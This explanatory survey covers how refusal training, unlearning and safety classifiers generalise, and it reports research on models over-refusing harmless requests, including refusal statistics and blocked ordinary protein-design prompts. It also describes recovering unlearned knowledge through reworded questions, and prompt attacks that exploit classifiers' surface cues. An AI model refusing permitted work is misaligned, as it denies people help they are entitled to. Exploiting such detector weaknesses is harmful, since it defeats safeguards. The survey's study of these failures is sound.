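| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0% | 95.75% | 0.99% |
| Database queries (SQL-1K) | 0.8% | 99.1% | 5.4% |
| Harmless counterparts of harmful requests (JailbreakBench) | 10% | 96% | 56% |
| Dangerous-sounding requests (OR-Bench, hard subset) | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| **Harmful requests answered** | | | |
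| SORRY-Bench | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |
| JailbreakBench | 80% | 0% | 3% |
| HEx-PHI | 84.6% | 0% | 2.1% |

The matched examples greatly reduced over-refusal with a small loss of safety, even though there were about 90 times fewer of them. But they only partly solved the problem. The paper's figures for Llama 3 show refusals above the untrained level on all five harmless tests, although its text puts them below that level. On two of the tests, the model still refused more than half of the requests.

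The harmless examples also had to match the triggers closely. When the researchers built the harmless half from triggers with one element dropped, refusals of everyday queries rose from 21% to 55%, almost as high as with the generic examples. The share of harmful SORRY-Bench requests that the model answered fell from 8.0% to 3.5%. Closely matched harmless examples thus make the model more useful, but also somewhat more likely to answer harmful requests.

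The near-total refusal of school mathematics looks like an extreme case. With the same generic data, a version of Qwen2.5 refused 30% of the mathematics questions. Llama 3 refused none when the researchers used reinforcement learning, which rewards replies that pass a rule-based check instead of training the model to imitate written ones. With reinforcement learning, however, the matched examples reduced safety more, raising the share of SORRY-Bench requests answered from 8% to 25%.

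### Why similar requests move together

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* explains the same spillover through the way training changes a model's weights. Suppose one training step teaches the model to refuse request x. To a first approximation, the effect on another request x′ is:

change in the probability of refusing x′ ∝ K(x′, x)

K measures how much the model's outputs for the two requests depend on the same weights in the same way. It is calculated from the gradients for each request, which describe how a small change to each weight would alter the model's output. If K is large, a training step that makes the model refuse x also makes it more likely to refuse x′.

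The researchers estimated K for small sets of harmful requests, harmless requests, and lookalikes, which sound dangerous but are harmless. One lookalike is a question about how to eliminate jobs at a company, and its harmful counterpart is about "terminating people I don't like". K between harmful requests and lookalikes stayed high throughout training, so standard refusal training raised refusals of both together and did little to separate them.

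Their remedy, contrastive refinement, adds a stage before refusal training. They trained a model's earlier layers to represent 250 harmless lookalikes from XSTest, a test of over-refusal, differently from 500 harmful requests, while keeping the later layers fixed. They then applied ordinary refusal training with 20,000 Alpaca examples and 1,000 harmful requests.

For comparison, they also tried simply adding the XSTest lookalikes, with answers, to the ordinary training data. On OR-Bench, the three methods gave these results:

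| Model and method | Harmless lookalikes answered | Safe replies to harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-7B** | | |
| Ordinary refusal training | 34% | 95% |
| With lookalikes added | 53% | 95% |
| With contrastive refinement | 71% | 94% |
| **Llama-3-8B** | | |
| Ordinary refusal training | 59% | 93% |
| With lookalikes added | 59% | 91% |
| With contrastive refinement | 85% | 91% |

The safety column is an average over five other tests. Contrastive refinement also improved compliance on XSTest, but those results are less informative because the training used the same prompts. It reduced general ability as well, lowering Llama's score on a set of difficult science questions from 56% to 51%.

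Adding lookalikes directly helped much less here than matched examples did in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*. One likely reason is that the XSTest prompts had no particular connection to the harmful requests in training, whereas the triggers came from those requests. Neither study tested the other's method, so it's unclear which works better with the same data.

### The wording of the refusal

The replies in the training data also affect the boundary. For *Refuse without Refusal*, researchers trained four base models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests. They kept the requests the same and varied only how the replies declined. Llama-3.1-8B then complied with the following shares of test requests:

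| Training reply to harmful requests | Harmful (AdvBench) | Harmful (MaliciousInstruct) | Harmless (XSTest) | Harmless (OKTest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then a reason | 2% | 2% | 39% | 41% |
| Stock refusal only | 3% | 2% | 48% | 44% |
| Reason only | 2% | 6% | 71% | 60% |
| Reason that names the requested action | 4% | 5% | 80% | 72% |

A reason-only reply might explain that an act is illegal and could hurt someone, without first apologising or announcing a refusal. Leaving out that stock opening greatly reduced over-refusal but slightly increased harmful compliance on one test. Naming the requested action in the reply helped further, probably because it tied the reply to what made the request harmful.

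Putting "Thank you for asking!" in front of each reason also reduced compliance with harmless XSTest requests, from 71% to 44%, even though it isn't a refusal. Using 15 different refusal sentences instead of one raised compliance from 39% to 55%, still well below the 71% with reasons alone. The researchers conclude that a fixed opening encourages the model to rely on superficial cues, because a single risky word can be enough to predict that opening.

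They also examined which words most affected the start of the model's reply to 79 harmless XSTest prompts. In the reason-only model, these words carried the meaning of the request in 78 cases. In the model trained on stock refusals and reasons, they did so in only seven cases. Most of that model's other cases involved a risky word, such as "kill" or "shoot".

### Counting refusals by stock phrases

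*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* and *Discern Truth from Falsehood* both measure over-refusal by searching replies for stock phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot". The first also counts an attack as successful if the reply to a harmful request contains none of these phrases.

This can produce errors in both directions. A reply that apologises and then gives a full answer counts as a refusal, while one that changes the subject or gives only a warning may count as an answer. The second error makes over-refusal look lower and harmful compliance look higher than they are. This method would also work poorly for comparing the replies in *Refuse without Refusal*, since a refusal that only gives a reason may contain no stock phrase. *Refuse without Refusal* used a language model as the judge, and the model's labels agreed closely with human ones.

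Phrase matching may make few errors on models that refuse in standard language. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) compared it with a panel of three language-model judges on 150 replies to biology prompts. The two methods agreed on 97.3% of the replies, and in all four disagreements phrase matching missed a hedged refusal. However, either method misses partial help if it sorts replies only into refusals and answers. In the main test, 15.8% of replies addressed the task but left out substantive parts.

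Newer evaluations often use finer labels. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), for example, uses a language model to label responses as direct answers, direct refusals or indirect refusals, and counts both kinds of refusal on harmless prompts as over-refusal.

### Harmful requests that disappear from the training data

The harmful half can also have gaps, some of them unintended. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to refuse political manipulation, propaganda and targeted persuasion while still answering factual questions about politics. To have the model write its own refusals, they gave it each harmful request with an instruction to refuse, then used a guard model, WildGuard, to check whether each reply was a refusal.

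The simplest procedure is to discard a request when the reply fails this check. This removed 8,009 of 40,293 requests (19.9%), which the researchers call the *drop set*. The loss is unlikely to be random, because the model tended to answer these requests even when told to refuse. The final training set may therefore lack some of the cases where an example would be most useful.

The researchers tried two ways to fill the gap:

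- *Grafting* attaches a general refusal, written for another request, to each discarded one.
- *Escalation* tries the same request again, with stronger instructions to refuse if necessary. This left only 79 requests without a usable refusal, or 0.2%.

Grafting takes few resources, but it adds generic replies of the kind that increased over-refusal in *Refuse without Refusal*. Escalation keeps a refusal written for the actual request. López-Ávila and colleagues don't rank the methods by how the finished models behave, so their results show that the gap can be filled but not how much filling it helps.

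Training on the escalated refusals alone raised the model's refusal rate on harmful political requests from 9.5% to 84.8%. Unsafe replies on three general tests of harmful requests fell from 26.3% to 0.14%, even though all the training requests were political. But the model also refused 74% of harmless XSTest prompts, up from 2%, so the apparent gain in general safety came largely with a much broader tendency to refuse.

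### Restoring the harmless side

López-Ávila and colleagues then added several kinds of harmless examples, training the model to keep its word probabilities on them close to the original model's. In a version trained without grafting or escalation, general harmless requests with answers from an outside dataset lowered XSTest refusals to 15.2%. Replacing those answers with Qwen3-8B's own, checked by WildGuard, lowered refusals to 5.2%, though unsafe replies rose modestly. Both the source of the answers and the checking changed, so it's unclear which mattered more.

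Another set contained 11,955 harmless requests that sound dangerous. They covered 18 types, including words with two meanings, violent figures of speech, political metaphors and questions about historical atrocities. Adding them also sharply reduced refusals on XSTest.

For boundary examples, the researchers generated pairs of requests on the same subject, one harmless and one harmful. In one pair, the harmless request is a question about the Australian Border Force's role in refugee policy in 2020, and the harmful one is for an argument that its enforcement of the policy was malicious and deserves condemnation. Adding the harmless requests from such pairs to the training data reduced refusals of harmless requests in new pairs from 32.9% to 4.2%. Refusals of the harmful requests fell only from 91.9% to 87.7%. A second model showed a similar pattern, but it still refused 28.7% of the harmless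 requests.

Many people would consider the harmful request about the Border Force ordinary political commentary. A model can learn from boundary pairs where its developers want the line, but the pairs can't show that the line is in the right place. López-Ávila and colleagues describe where to draw the line as a normative choice for whoever deploys the model.

The evidence covers only one topic and mostly one model. Repeating some training runs with a different random seed changed XSTest refusals by up to eight percentage points, so small differences in refusals between training sets may be due to chance. The boundary pairs had a much larger effect.

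### Unfamiliar phrasings

A model can also fail to refuse harmful requests that are phrased unlike those in its training, and even a difference in length can matter. López-Ávila and colleagues found that training on requests of deliberately varied lengths led to more refusals of harmful political requests than training on requests whose length was not controlled. The difference appeared at every length they tested and was largest for requests of two to eight words.

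In *Refuse without Refusal*, Llama-3.1-8B was trained on stock refusals with reasons. It then complied with 2% of direct harmful requests, but with an average of 21% on four other tests, which include less familiar phrasings. The tests contain different requests, so phrasing may explain only part of the difference. Training on reasons alone gave almost the same average, 20%. It made the model better at recognising harmless requests, but not at recognising harmful ones in unfamiliar forms.

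### Over-refusal in 2026

XSTest, released in 2023, was the first benchmark dedicated to over-refusal. It has 250 handwritten safe prompts that resemble harmful ones, and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. OR-Bench followed in 2024 with 80,000 automatically generated prompts. It tested 32 models and found that safer models tended to refuse more harmless requests. Researchers still use both benchmarks, but the prompts have been public for years, and methods such as contrastive refinement now train models on some of them.

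Leading developers report very low over-refusal in their own general tests. A review on the forum LessWrong, *Claude Opus 4.5: Model Card, Alignment and Safety*, gives refusal rates on harmless requests of 0.23% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.05% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi gives a rate of 0.04% for the next Opus model on harmless requests with rich context. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes over-refusal on sensitive topics as rare. It also reports that the model gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models.

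Sensitive technical fields remain harder. On cybersecurity tests in its coding tool, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones. Anthropic also expects the separate classifiers around Fable 5.1 to keep blocking some harmless uses, so users may not get an answer even when the model itself rarely refuses.

Weidener and colleagues tested 19 models on 141 protein-design prompts in May 2026. Each set of three prompts applied the same task to an ordinary human protein, a protein from a dangerous pathogen, and a toxin or a protein from a tightly regulated organism. Refusal rates ranged from less than 1% to about 95%. Kimi K2.6 had the highest rate, which means it must have refused more than 80% of the prompts about ordinary human proteins. Claude models also refused often, but the researchers attribute this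 mainly to the service they used to access the models, not to the models' weights.

Each model's score for telling the prompts apart was its refusal rate on the riskiest group minus its rate on the ordinary proteins. Grok 4.20 scored highest, at 0.79, although it ranked only seventh in total refusals. The measure treats refusals in the riskiest group as correct, but those prompts describe research that could be legitimate. A high score therefore shows that a model distinguishes the groups, but not whether it should refuse the riskiest prompts.

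## What does a model forget when the target is a set of texts or questions?

Refusal training changes how a model replies but usually leaves its knowledge in place. Unlearning aims to remove the knowledge itself, using a forget set and usually a retain set, made up of texts or question-and-answer pairs. As in refusal training, the model can generalise too narrowly or too broadly from these examples. A miss in unlearning is called *under-forgetting*, where the model still reveals target knowledge, for instance when someone rewords the question. Spillover is called *over-forgetting*, where the model loses knowledge it should have kept.

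### Untraining and unlearning

What counts as under-forgetting depends on what the forget set stands for. Triantafillou and colleagues call the removal of particular examples' influence *untraining* and reserve *unlearning* for the removal of the whole concept behind them. Let D be the training data, S the forget set, and S_full every example of the concept in D. The ideal results are then:

- untraining: a model like one trained on D without S
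- unlearning: a model like one trained on D without S_full

Two training runs on the same data give slightly different weights, so the definitions compare probabilities, not individual models. A standard definition of untraining requires that, for every set R of possible weights,

Pr(retrained model in R) ≤ e^ε · Pr(untrained model in R) + δ

and that the same holds with the two models swapped. If ε and δ are both zero, the two procedures are statistically identical. For unlearning, Triantafillou and colleagues offer only a sketch of a definition and leave open how to measure closeness.

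The two goals come apart when the model would have learned the same thing without the forget set. Researchers measure how much a model depends on a single example with a memorisation score:

memorisation score = Pr(correct if the example was in training) − Pr(correct if it was left out)

If a model gets an example right 90% of the time when trained on it and 89% of the time otherwise, the score is only 0.01. When the forget set contains only such examples, untraining requires almost no change to the model, but unlearning requires a large one because the model also learned the concept from many other examples.

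Triantafillou and colleagues illustrate this with a forget set of two circles and one star. After perfect untraining, the model still classifies the circles correctly, because many other circles remain in the training data, but it misclassifies the rarer star. After perfect unlearning, it misclassifies all circles and stars. Similarly, untraining 100 of the thousands of virology papers in a model's training data may leave its knowledge of virology about the same.

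The distinction affects how researchers should test a method. If someone has demanded that their data be deleted, a suitable test is whether an outsider can tell that the model was trained on it. A model could pass that test and still retain all the dangerous information in its forget set. Triantafillou and colleagues also describe experiments on removing corrupted training data. Methods designed for untraining failed badly in these experiments when researchers had found only some of the corrupted examples.

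The target of unlearning is harder to specify, since a few papers on a virus could represent one technique, virology or scientific writing in general. Developers who start from someone else's model may not know whether its training data included the texts in their forget set. Filtering the data before training, as in *Deep Ignorance*, comes closer to the ideal of a model that was never trained on the concept, but retraining a finished model from scratch is usually too expensive, so developers adjust the existing model's weights.

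### RMU

WMDP, the benchmark whose biology questions *Deep Ignorance* used, is a common target for this work. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *The WMDP Benchmark*, along with the unlearning method RMU. The benchmark has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. Developers typically train on a collection of articles and test with the questions, so the articles and the questions are separate proxies for the same hazardous knowledge.

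RMU changes the activations at one layer of the model. Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, describe the procedure, which amounts to four steps:

1. Draw a random vector u of length 1 and multiply it by a fixed number c. The result, c·u, stays the same throughout training.
2. Run forget texts through the model and measure how far their activations are from c·u.
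3. Run retain texts through both the model and a frozen copy of the original, and measure how far apart the two sets of activations are.
4. Adjust the model's weights to reduce both distances, then repeat with more texts.

The loss adds the two distances:

loss = average of ‖h_new(forget text) − c·u‖² + α · average of ‖h_new(retain text) − h_old(retain text)‖²

Here h_new and h_old are the activations of the changing model and the frozen copy, and α sets the weight given to changes on the retain set. Suppose each activation had only two numbers. If c·u is (6, 4) and a forget text's activation is (2, 1), the first squared distance is 4² + 3² = 25. With α = 100, moving a retain text's activation from (1, 3) to (1.5, 3) would add 100 × 0.25, which is also 25. Training therefore favours changes that move the activations of forget texts a long way and those of retain texts very little.

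After successful training, every forget text produces roughly the same meaningless activation at the chosen layer, so the later layers receive little information about the input. Dang and colleagues show mathematically, under simplifying assumptions, that this makes the model's next-word scores more random, which leads to wrong or nonsensical answers.

RMU's effect depends on c and on the layer. If the original activations are longer than c, the first distance may never become small, which makes RMU less effective in the middle and later layers. Dang and colleagues therefore propose Adaptive RMU, which replaces c with a multiple of the length of each forget text's original activation.

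The loss doesn't specify which part of a forget text is dangerous. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes RMU as pushing the activation of each forget token towards the same random vector, so it treats harmless words in a dangerous article the same as the rest. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticises RMU and similar methods for this and proposes a more selective version. A model can reduce RMU's loss by detecting anything that separates the forget texts from the retain texts, even if it has little to do with the intended target.

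### Lowering probabilities and training refusals

Other methods act on the model's answers. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training to make the answers in the forget set less likely, but it often damages unrelated knowledge. GradDiff adds ordinary training on the retain set to limit this damage. NPO (negative preference optimisation) treats the forget answers as undesirable outputs, and PDU treats unlearning as a constrained optimisation problem. But lowering the probability of one answer necessarily raises the probability of others. Triantafillou and colleagues describe a finding that, after gradient ascent or NPO, some of that probability goes to paraphrases with the same information.

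A third group trains the model to refuse instead of giving the forgotten answer. JensUn trains it to reply "No idea". JensUn++ uses the reply the original model gives to questions it can't answer, such as one about the currency of an invented country. For one Llama model, this reply is "I am unable to verify this information." JensUn++ adds "Unfortunately," to the front because the model still revealed some of the target facts with the plain reply. On the retain set, both methods train the model to keep its word probabilities close to the original model's.

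A model that had never seen the information would often guess instead of refusing. But guesses about real people can be harmful, so Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, prefer refusals. They found that a model trained to forget with GradDiff answered a question about Britney Spears with invented allegations of abuse.

Some researchers instead suppress selected internal features, as in *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025). With all of these methods, a low score may show only that the model no longer expresses some knowledge, and deliberate attempts can often recover part of it.

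### Early warnings in 2024

Researchers have usually tested unlearning with one set of questions the model should fail and another it should answer. In *Position*, Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) surveyed 72 unlearning papers from that year and found that 82% used this design. They argued that separate sets make the task too easy, because a method can do well by recognising which set a question comes from.

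One of their examples was TOFU, a benchmark of questions about fictional authors. A blocklist that left the model unchanged scored between 99.7% and 100% on both sets. It searched each question and answer for the full name of any author to be forgotten, and replied with a refusal if it found one.

They then put two questions in a single prompt, one about an author the model should forget and one about an author it should retain. A model trained to refuse tended to refuse both questions. A classifier-based method could refuse too much or too little, and in one case it answered both. The performance of plain gradient ascent changed less between single and combined questions, but it was already worse on the single ones.

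For WMDP, researchers took harmless questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and replaced one wrong answer option with "SARS-CoV-2", a term that appears often in the forget texts. The right answer was still there, so accuracy should not have fallen. The original Zephyr-7B model's accuracy generally rose, but the accuracy of the version unlearned with RMU fell by 28 percentage points, to almost the level of random guessing.

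The original RMU results, which Thaker and colleagues reprint, show a sign of over-forgetting. RMU lowered accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 63.7% to 31.2%, and overall MMLU accuracy only from 58.1% to 57.1%. But accuracy fell from 52.4% to 25.9% on MMLU's virology questions and from 65% to 45% on its computer security questions.

### SUITE and the Challenger disaster

Peleg and colleagues built SUITE, published in July 2026, to measure both kinds of error in more detail. It covers four topics: the Challenger disaster, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's medical history and Britney Spears's conservatorship. For each topic, Gemini 3 Pro extracted 25 facts, which the researchers checked with ChatGPT and by hand. The questions about Challenger, the space shuttle that broke apart in 1986, show how the test works:

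| Kind of question | Example of what it asks | Used in |
|---|---|---|
| **To forget** | | |
| Direct | How many seconds after liftoff Challenger broke apart | Training and test |
| Reverse | Which shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff | Training and test |
| Indirect | How many seconds into the flight the disaster of January 1986 happened | Test only |
| **To retain** | | |
| Closest in meaning | When the shuttle Challenger first flew | Training and test |
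| Near in meaning | Facts about the shuttle Columbia | Training and test |
| Same sentence form | How many seconds after the starting gun Usain Bolt finished the 100 metres | Training and test |
| Same wording | How deep the Challenger Deep is | Training and test |
| General knowledge | When Julius Caesar was killed | Training and test |

The researchers sorted the retain questions into 16 levels by how far their meaning is from the target, and used the five most distant levels only in the test. Even when a kind of question appears in both training and test, the specific retain questions differ.

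Language models also wrote 15 versions of each forget question, using different wordings and blanks to fill in. A fact counts as revealed if the model's answer to any version contains it. This standard is strict but sensible for knowledge that should be gone, since a user needs only one version to work.

The researchers first trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on a narrower set, modelled on an earlier benchmark. Its forget questions were all direct, and its retain questions covered only topics at a moderate distance from the disaster. They then trained the same model on SUITE's fuller set. In the table, the first figure in each group is the share of facts revealed by direct questions, the second adds indirect questions, and the third is for reverse questions. Retain accuracy is the share of SUITE's retain questions answered correctly.

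| Method | Facts revealed, narrow training | Retain accuracy | Facts revealed, SUITE training | Retain accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 92 / 92 / 100% | 51.1% | – | – |
| GradDiff | 0 / 12 / 8% | 23.8% | 4 / 4 / 0% | 45.2% |
| NPO | 16 / 28 / 92% | 40.8% | 8 / 12 / 0% | 39.8% |
| PDU | 12 / 24 / 92% | 39.5% | 12 / 20 / 24% | 46.8% |
| RMU | 4 / 80 / 100% | 46.9% | 8 / 68 / 96% | 49.8% |
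| JensUn | 0 / 0 / 12% | 45.7% | 0 / 0 / 0% | 49.1% |
| JensUn++ | 0 / 0 / 4% | 47.1% | 0 / 0 / 0% | 50.5% |

After narrow training, RMU worked well on direct questions alone, with the model revealing only one of the 25 facts. The model revealed 20 when indirect questions were included, and reverse questions brought out all 25.

The answer to every reverse question is the disaster or its shuttle, so a model may get it right while remembering little more than that Challenger was lost. The answers to the indirect questions are the facts themselves, which makes the rise from 4% to 80% on those questions stronger evidence of under-forgetting than the reverse result.

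### A filter for one capitalised word

Peleg and colleagues found a likely explanation by asking ten harmless questions containing the word "Challenger", such as which company makes the Dodge Challenger and which letter is the first to appear twice in the word. After narrow training, the RMU model answered all ten with gibberish. When the researchers changed the word to lowercase "challenger", the model gave plausible answers to all ten, though many were wrong. It correctly named Dodge when asked about the "challenger" car.

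In the narrow training set, the word "Challenger" appeared in the questions to forget but not in those to retain. The model trained with RMU had apparently learned to scramble its activations whenever this token appeared, regardless of the subject. This explains both errors, since the question about a car contains the token and the indirect question about the 1986 disaster doesn't. The result resembles a case-sensitive blocklist with a single entry, although the developers had specified the target with hundreds of examples.

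Other methods made different mistakes on these questions. Six of JensUn's ten answers to the capitalised versions contained "No", as did two of its answers to the lower-case ones. GradDiff's answers to both versions were poor. NPO's answers were mostly fluent, but two mentioned the Challenger disaster, which the model should have forgotten, when the questions were about something else. PDU's and JensUn++'s answers were all fluent, although PDU still revealed 92% of the facts in response to reverse questions.

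### Can related facts restore what was forgotten?

Indirect questions can also recover a forgotten fact because the model infers it from other facts it retains. *UIPE* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that has forgotten that a patient has diabetes. If the model retains the facts that the patient needs regular insulin and that doctors use insulin to treat diabetes, it can infer the diagnosis.

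To test this, they used GPT-4 to invent 12 people with 10 attributes each, then wrote a target fact and a related fact for every attribute. They trained a Llama 2 model on both kinds of fact and used gradient ascent to remove only the targets. This model forgot the targets less well than one that had never learned the related facts. When they also removed the related facts, the model forgot the targets better, and its general performance was similar.

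Another possible explanation for the comparison is that training on related facts may have taught the model the target facts more firmly, so it wouldn't need to infer anything when answering. Either way, removing related facts as well has a drawback, because developers often want to keep them. A hospital might reasonably remove a patient's prescriptions along with the diagnosis, but it can't remove the fact that insulin treats diabetes without damaging the model's medical knowledge.

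### How much did better examples help?

Training on SUITE's fuller set greatly reduced how much models revealed under most methods. The share of facts revealed by reverse questions fell from 92% to zero for NPO and from 92% to 24% for PDU. GradDiff's retain accuracy almost doubled, but NPO's fell by one point.

RMU barely benefited. Its model's answers to direct and indirect questions still revealed 68% of the facts about Challenger, and its answers to reverse questions revealed 96%. Even at the highest learning rate the researchers tried, the answers to reverse questions revealed 76% of the facts, while the model's accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, had fallen from 58% to 23.5%, about the level of guessing.

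Another version of RMU might still work. The researchers tuned the learning rate and the weight on the retain set but took the remaining settings from earlier work, and Dang and colleagues show that RMU is sensitive to the layer and to c. RMU was also designed to remove a broad field using long articles, whereas in SUITE it has to remove 25 facts using short questions.

The comparison between the training sets also somewhat favours SUITE, because the researchers chose settings for the SUITE-trained models using results on all kinds of Challenger questions, but used only direct questions and nearby retain questions for the models trained on the narrow set. With 25 facts, each one changes the result by four percentage points, so small differences between methods mean little.

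The other three topics are a better check because the researchers tuned the methods only on Challenger. They had the same Llama model unlearn all four topics one after another, testing every method except RMU. Across the topics, the share of facts the model revealed in answer to any kind of question fell from 95% to 3% with JensUn++ and to 14% with JensUn, but 77% of the JensUn model's replies to forget questions were gibberish. On the Salem witch trials, models trained with GradDiff, NPO or PDU still revealed 72% to 80% of the facts, mostly in answer to reverse questions. Good training examples therefore helped, but the choice of method still mattered.

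JensUn++ also made the model forget too much near its targets. After unlearning Steve Jobs's medical history, the model correctly gave his symbolic annual salary of one dollar but refused to say which friend had travelled with him to India in 1974. It also refused a harmless question about the material on the nose of the shuttle Challenger. These errors resemble over-refusal, as expected from a method that unlearns by training refusals.

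### Does the retain set define the effective forget set?

Peleg and colleagues argue that the retain set defines the effective forget set, meaning everything the model actually loses. They reason that only the retain examples show where forgetting should stop.

The retain questions closest to the forget topic give the clearest support. Before unlearning, the Llama model answered 44% of the questions about the shuttle Challenger that had nothing to do with the disaster. The narrow retain set had no such questions, and the models trained on it with GradDiff, RMU, JensUn and JensUn++ all scored zero on them. With SUITE's fuller set, JensUn++ scored 36%. The fuller set also added reverse questions to the forget side, but there is no obvious reason these would bring back knowledge of the shuttle.

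Other experiments make the claim look too strong. The researchers trained JensUn++ again, leaving out one kind of retain question at a time:

| Retain questions in training | Overall retain accuracy | Same sentence form | Same wording | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 50.5% | 32% | 62% | 88% |
| Without same sentence form | 48.5% | 30% | 64% | 86% |
| Without same wording | 49.5% | 31% | 68% | 85% |
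| Without general knowledge | 50.0% | 33% | 66% | 86% |

No version revealed any of the target facts, and leaving out one kind of retain question never greatly reduced accuracy on that kind. Accuracy on questions that shared wording with the target even rose when those questions were left out. Peleg and colleagues suggest that the questions on the shuttle already showed the model harmless uses of "Challenger". The kinds of retain question thus partly substitute for each other. However, this experiment didn't remove the ones graded by meaning, which may matter most.

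How training examples are arranged also matters. SUITE pairs each forget question with a retain question of similar form, such as the ones about Challenger's breakup and Usain Bolt's race. Without this pairing, models trained with GradDiff revealed 40% of the facts instead of 4%, and those trained with PDU revealed 72% instead of 36%. Models trained with JensUn++ still revealed none, and retain accuracy showed no clear trend. Pairing therefore mainly reduced under-forgetting, perhaps because a model that must treat similar sentences differently can't rely on their form.

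*SHRED* (Hu, Rostami and colleagues, 2026) removes the content of forget texts without using a separate retain set. It relies on the observation that the distinctive parts of a text, such as names, dates and technical terms, are usually the hardest for a model to predict. SHRED selects the least predictable tokens in each forget text and trains the model to stop producing them. It trains the model to keep its original predictions on the remaining tokens, so the ordinary words in the forget texts serve as the retain set.

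Hu and colleagues tested SHRED on a benchmark of news articles. The model's score for reproducing the target articles fell from 0.584 to 0.202, close to the 0.208 of a model retrained without them. But its score for knowledge of other news, which should have stayed the same, fell from 0.552 to 0.389, while the retrained model scored 0.550. SHRED therefore removed roughly the right amount of the target but also a substantial part of the neighbouring knowledge. On a similar benchmark of books, the score for retained knowledge fell from 0.669 to 0.519. That was still slightly better than the best method that used a retain set, and RMU, which also used one, scored zero.

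A retain set is therefore not necessary for keeping some knowledge, and it doesn't guarantee that the model will keep it. It protects the examples it contains and often similar ones. Whether the model can still answer questions that resemble neither the retain set nor the forget set depends on how the method generalises, which developers can find out only by testing.

### WMDP++ and closely related safe knowledge

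This damage can easily go unnoticed in a broad test. Suppose 2% of the questions in a general test concern virology, and unlearning lowers accuracy on them by 50 percentage points. If nothing else changes, the overall score falls by only one point.

In August 2026, Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026), in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, introduced WMDP++, which adds boundary questions to WMDP, on safe specialist subjects close to the hazardous ones. GPT-5.2 identified 25 subject categories in the WMDP questions for each field and wrote four safe questions per category, giving 100 for biology and 100 for cybersecurity. The table shows accuracy before and after unlearning with RMU:

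| Model and field | Hazardous questions (WMDP) | General knowledge (MMLU) | School and college questions in the field | Boundary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, biology | 65.9% → 31.7% | 58.7% → 57.6% | 72.0% → 69.2% | 98% → 47% |
| Zephyr-7B, cybersecurity | 41.8% → 30.4% | 58.7% → 57.6% | 56.5% → 52.0% | 96% → 46% |
| Llama-3-8B, biology | 69.1% → 25.0% | 60.1% → 40.2% | 74.7% → 37.9% | 100% → 26% |
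| Llama-3-8B, cybersecurity | 44.4% → 26.6% | 60.1% → 23.0% | 55.5% → 25.5% | 97% → 25% |

After unlearning in biology, Zephyr-7B's accuracy fell by about one point on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and by about three on MMLU's school and college biology questions. It fell by 51 points on the boundary questions, more than on the hazardous questions. Someone who checked only MMLU, or even only its biology questions, would have missed most of the damage.

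In the Llama results, general knowledge collapsed as well, so the boundary questions add less information. RMU's settings may have suited this model badly, since the best values of c and the layer vary between models.

The boundary questions also have weaknesses. A language model wrote them, and a human expert checked only the cybersecurity ones, because checking the biology questions would have taken specialists too much time. If some of the biology questions overlap with hazardous knowledge, part of the loss in biology would be intended. But the loss on the cybersecurity questions, which the expert judged correct and safe, was almost as large. The questions may also be easier than their specialist subjects suggest, since the original models answered 96% to 100% of them correctly. With 100 questions per field, chance could explain a difference of several points but not one of 50.

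Methods other than RMU also over-forgot. When Zephyr-7B was tested on biology questions, three of the four other methods kept less of the safe boundary knowledge than RMU, scoring between 26% and 36%. The fourth, a simplified form of NPO called simNPO, kept more than RMU, scoring 67%, but it removed less of the dangerous knowledge. Its accuracy on the hazardous questions was still 45.6%, compared with 31.7% for RMU.

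RMU thus made models forget too much in WMDP++ and too little in SUITE. A plausible reason is that the forget sets differed. Articles on dangerous biology share a large technical vocabulary with safe biology, so many kinds of specialist question may set off the scrambling that RMU trains into the model. The direct Challenger questions all contained one conspicuous word, and any question without it avoided the scrambling. The tests also differ, since SUITE counts a fact as revealed if any of dozens of open questions brings it out, while WMDP scores answers to single multiple-choice questions. Neither study used the other's questions, so the explanation remains untested.

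## What does a trained classifier take the target to be?

After narrow unlearning with RMU, a model reacted to the word "Challenger" rather than to the disaster its developers had in mind. A classifier trained to detect a target can fail in the same way. Its training rewards any feature that separates the texts labelled as target from those labelled harmless, and the easiest such feature to learn may have little to do with the target.

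### How labels become a decision

A typical text classifier has two parts. A language model turns the text, or each token in it, into a list of numbers h. A final layer then computes a score between 0 and 1:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(w·h + b)))

Here w holds one weight for each number in h, and b is a constant. Training adjusts w and b, and sometimes the language model too, to reduce a loss of −log p on each item labelled as target and −log(1 − p) on each item labelled harmless. If w·h + b is 2, the score p is 0.88. The loss is then 0.13 if the item is labelled as target and 2.13 if it is labelled harmless, so training would change the weights much more in the second case. The item is caught if the threshold is 0.5 but passes if it is 0.9.

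A classifier's training loss depends on the labels but not on the reasons for them. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) explains how this affects classifiers for prompt attacks, in which text given to a model contains instructions meant to override those of its developers. If a surface feature, such as a word or its position, predicts the labels better than the writer's intent does, a classifier can reach a low loss by using the feature instead.

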